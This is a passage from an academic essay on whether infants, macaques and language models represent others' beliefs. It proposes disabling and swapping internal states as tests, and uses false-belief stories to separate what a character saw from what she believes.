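Researchers can test Whiten's argument about shared states by disabling parts of a brain or model. Two subjects might behave identically across four cues and four responses but differ internally. If one has a separate link for each of the sixteen combinations, disabling one link leaves the other fifteen combinations intact. If the other relies on a single shared state, disabling that state affects all sixteen.

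Swapping a state between stories is a stronger test than disabling it. Researchers could take the state that a model forms when a character leaves the room and copy it into a story where she stays and watches the object being moved. If a single state is responsible, the model should now predict that she will look in the old place and be surprised to find it empty, and it should recommend that a friend who wants to help tell her about the move. Its answers about where the object really is should stay correct. A state taken from a story where she wears a blindfold or falls asleep should have the same effects.

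This pattern would favour mindreading over a collection of narrow rules. It would also answer the logical problem where the alternative is such a collection, because the two hypotheses would make different predictions. None of the three main studies comes close to showing the whole pattern.

| | Cues to what the agent knows | Responses recorded | What changing the internal state did |
|---|---|---|---|
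| Hyde and colleagues, infants | Turned head, with opaque or transparent boxes | Brain activity only | Not tested |
| Hayashi and colleagues, macaques | Actor behind a curtain or wall | Where the monkey looked | Removed the preference for the predicted box |
| Prakash and colleagues, language models | Who did what, and sentences about who can observe whom | Answers to one kind of question | Changed the answers as predicted |

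Prakash and colleagues' study describes most exactly what the state does, but it covers few cues and only one response. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent searches for parts of pretrained models that are specific to theory of mind. If researchers found such a part, they would still have to show that one state within it responds to many cues and controls many responses.

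### Who saw what, or who believes what

Even if a model passed the whole test, the shared state might still track what a character has seen rather than what she believes. The first of Prakash and colleagues' lookbacks shows how easily this could happen. The model stores who handled which container and what went into it, and retrieves that record when asked about Carla's belief. It could answer a question about what Carla poured from the same record. The record looks much like Butterfill and Apperly's registration.

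The basic stories can't separate the two, because no character in them is mistaken. Each character fills one container and nobody changes its contents afterwards, so a character either knows what is in a container or doesn't. No one was mistaken in the experiment with the pointing bonobos either.

To test whether a state inside a model tracks what a character saw or what she believes, researchers need stories in which the two differ. For example, Carla might see the cup filled with coffee, and then Bob, whom she trusts, might falsely tell her that he has replaced it with tea. A state that tracks what she saw would still represent coffee, while one that tracks her belief would now represent tea. Other stories could have her wrongly infer what is in a cup she has never looked into, or mistake one thing for another, as in the film with the two-coloured robot. If one state followed her belief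 in all these cases, and swapping it changed the model's predictions of what she would say and do, the hypothesis that it tracks only what she saw would have failed.

A sceptic could still describe the state as a summary of the information that has reached the agent. But that summary would cover what the agent has seen, heard and concluded, whether true or false, and would predict what she does. Whether to call it a belief attribution depends on what it takes to represent something, which is Buckner's question. Swapping states can show what a state responds to and what it controls, but determining what the state is about requires a theory of representation.

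Under some theories, a mindreader needs more than a state that records one character's belief. Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is like a small programming language built around words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A person can combine these without limit, as in "Alice knows that Bob wants", and apply them to any number of people. Researchers would therefore also have to find out whether a model reuses the same parts when it works out what Alice thinks Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues' two-character stories are too simple to test this, and it isn't clear from them exactly what information the model retrieves when one character can see the other.
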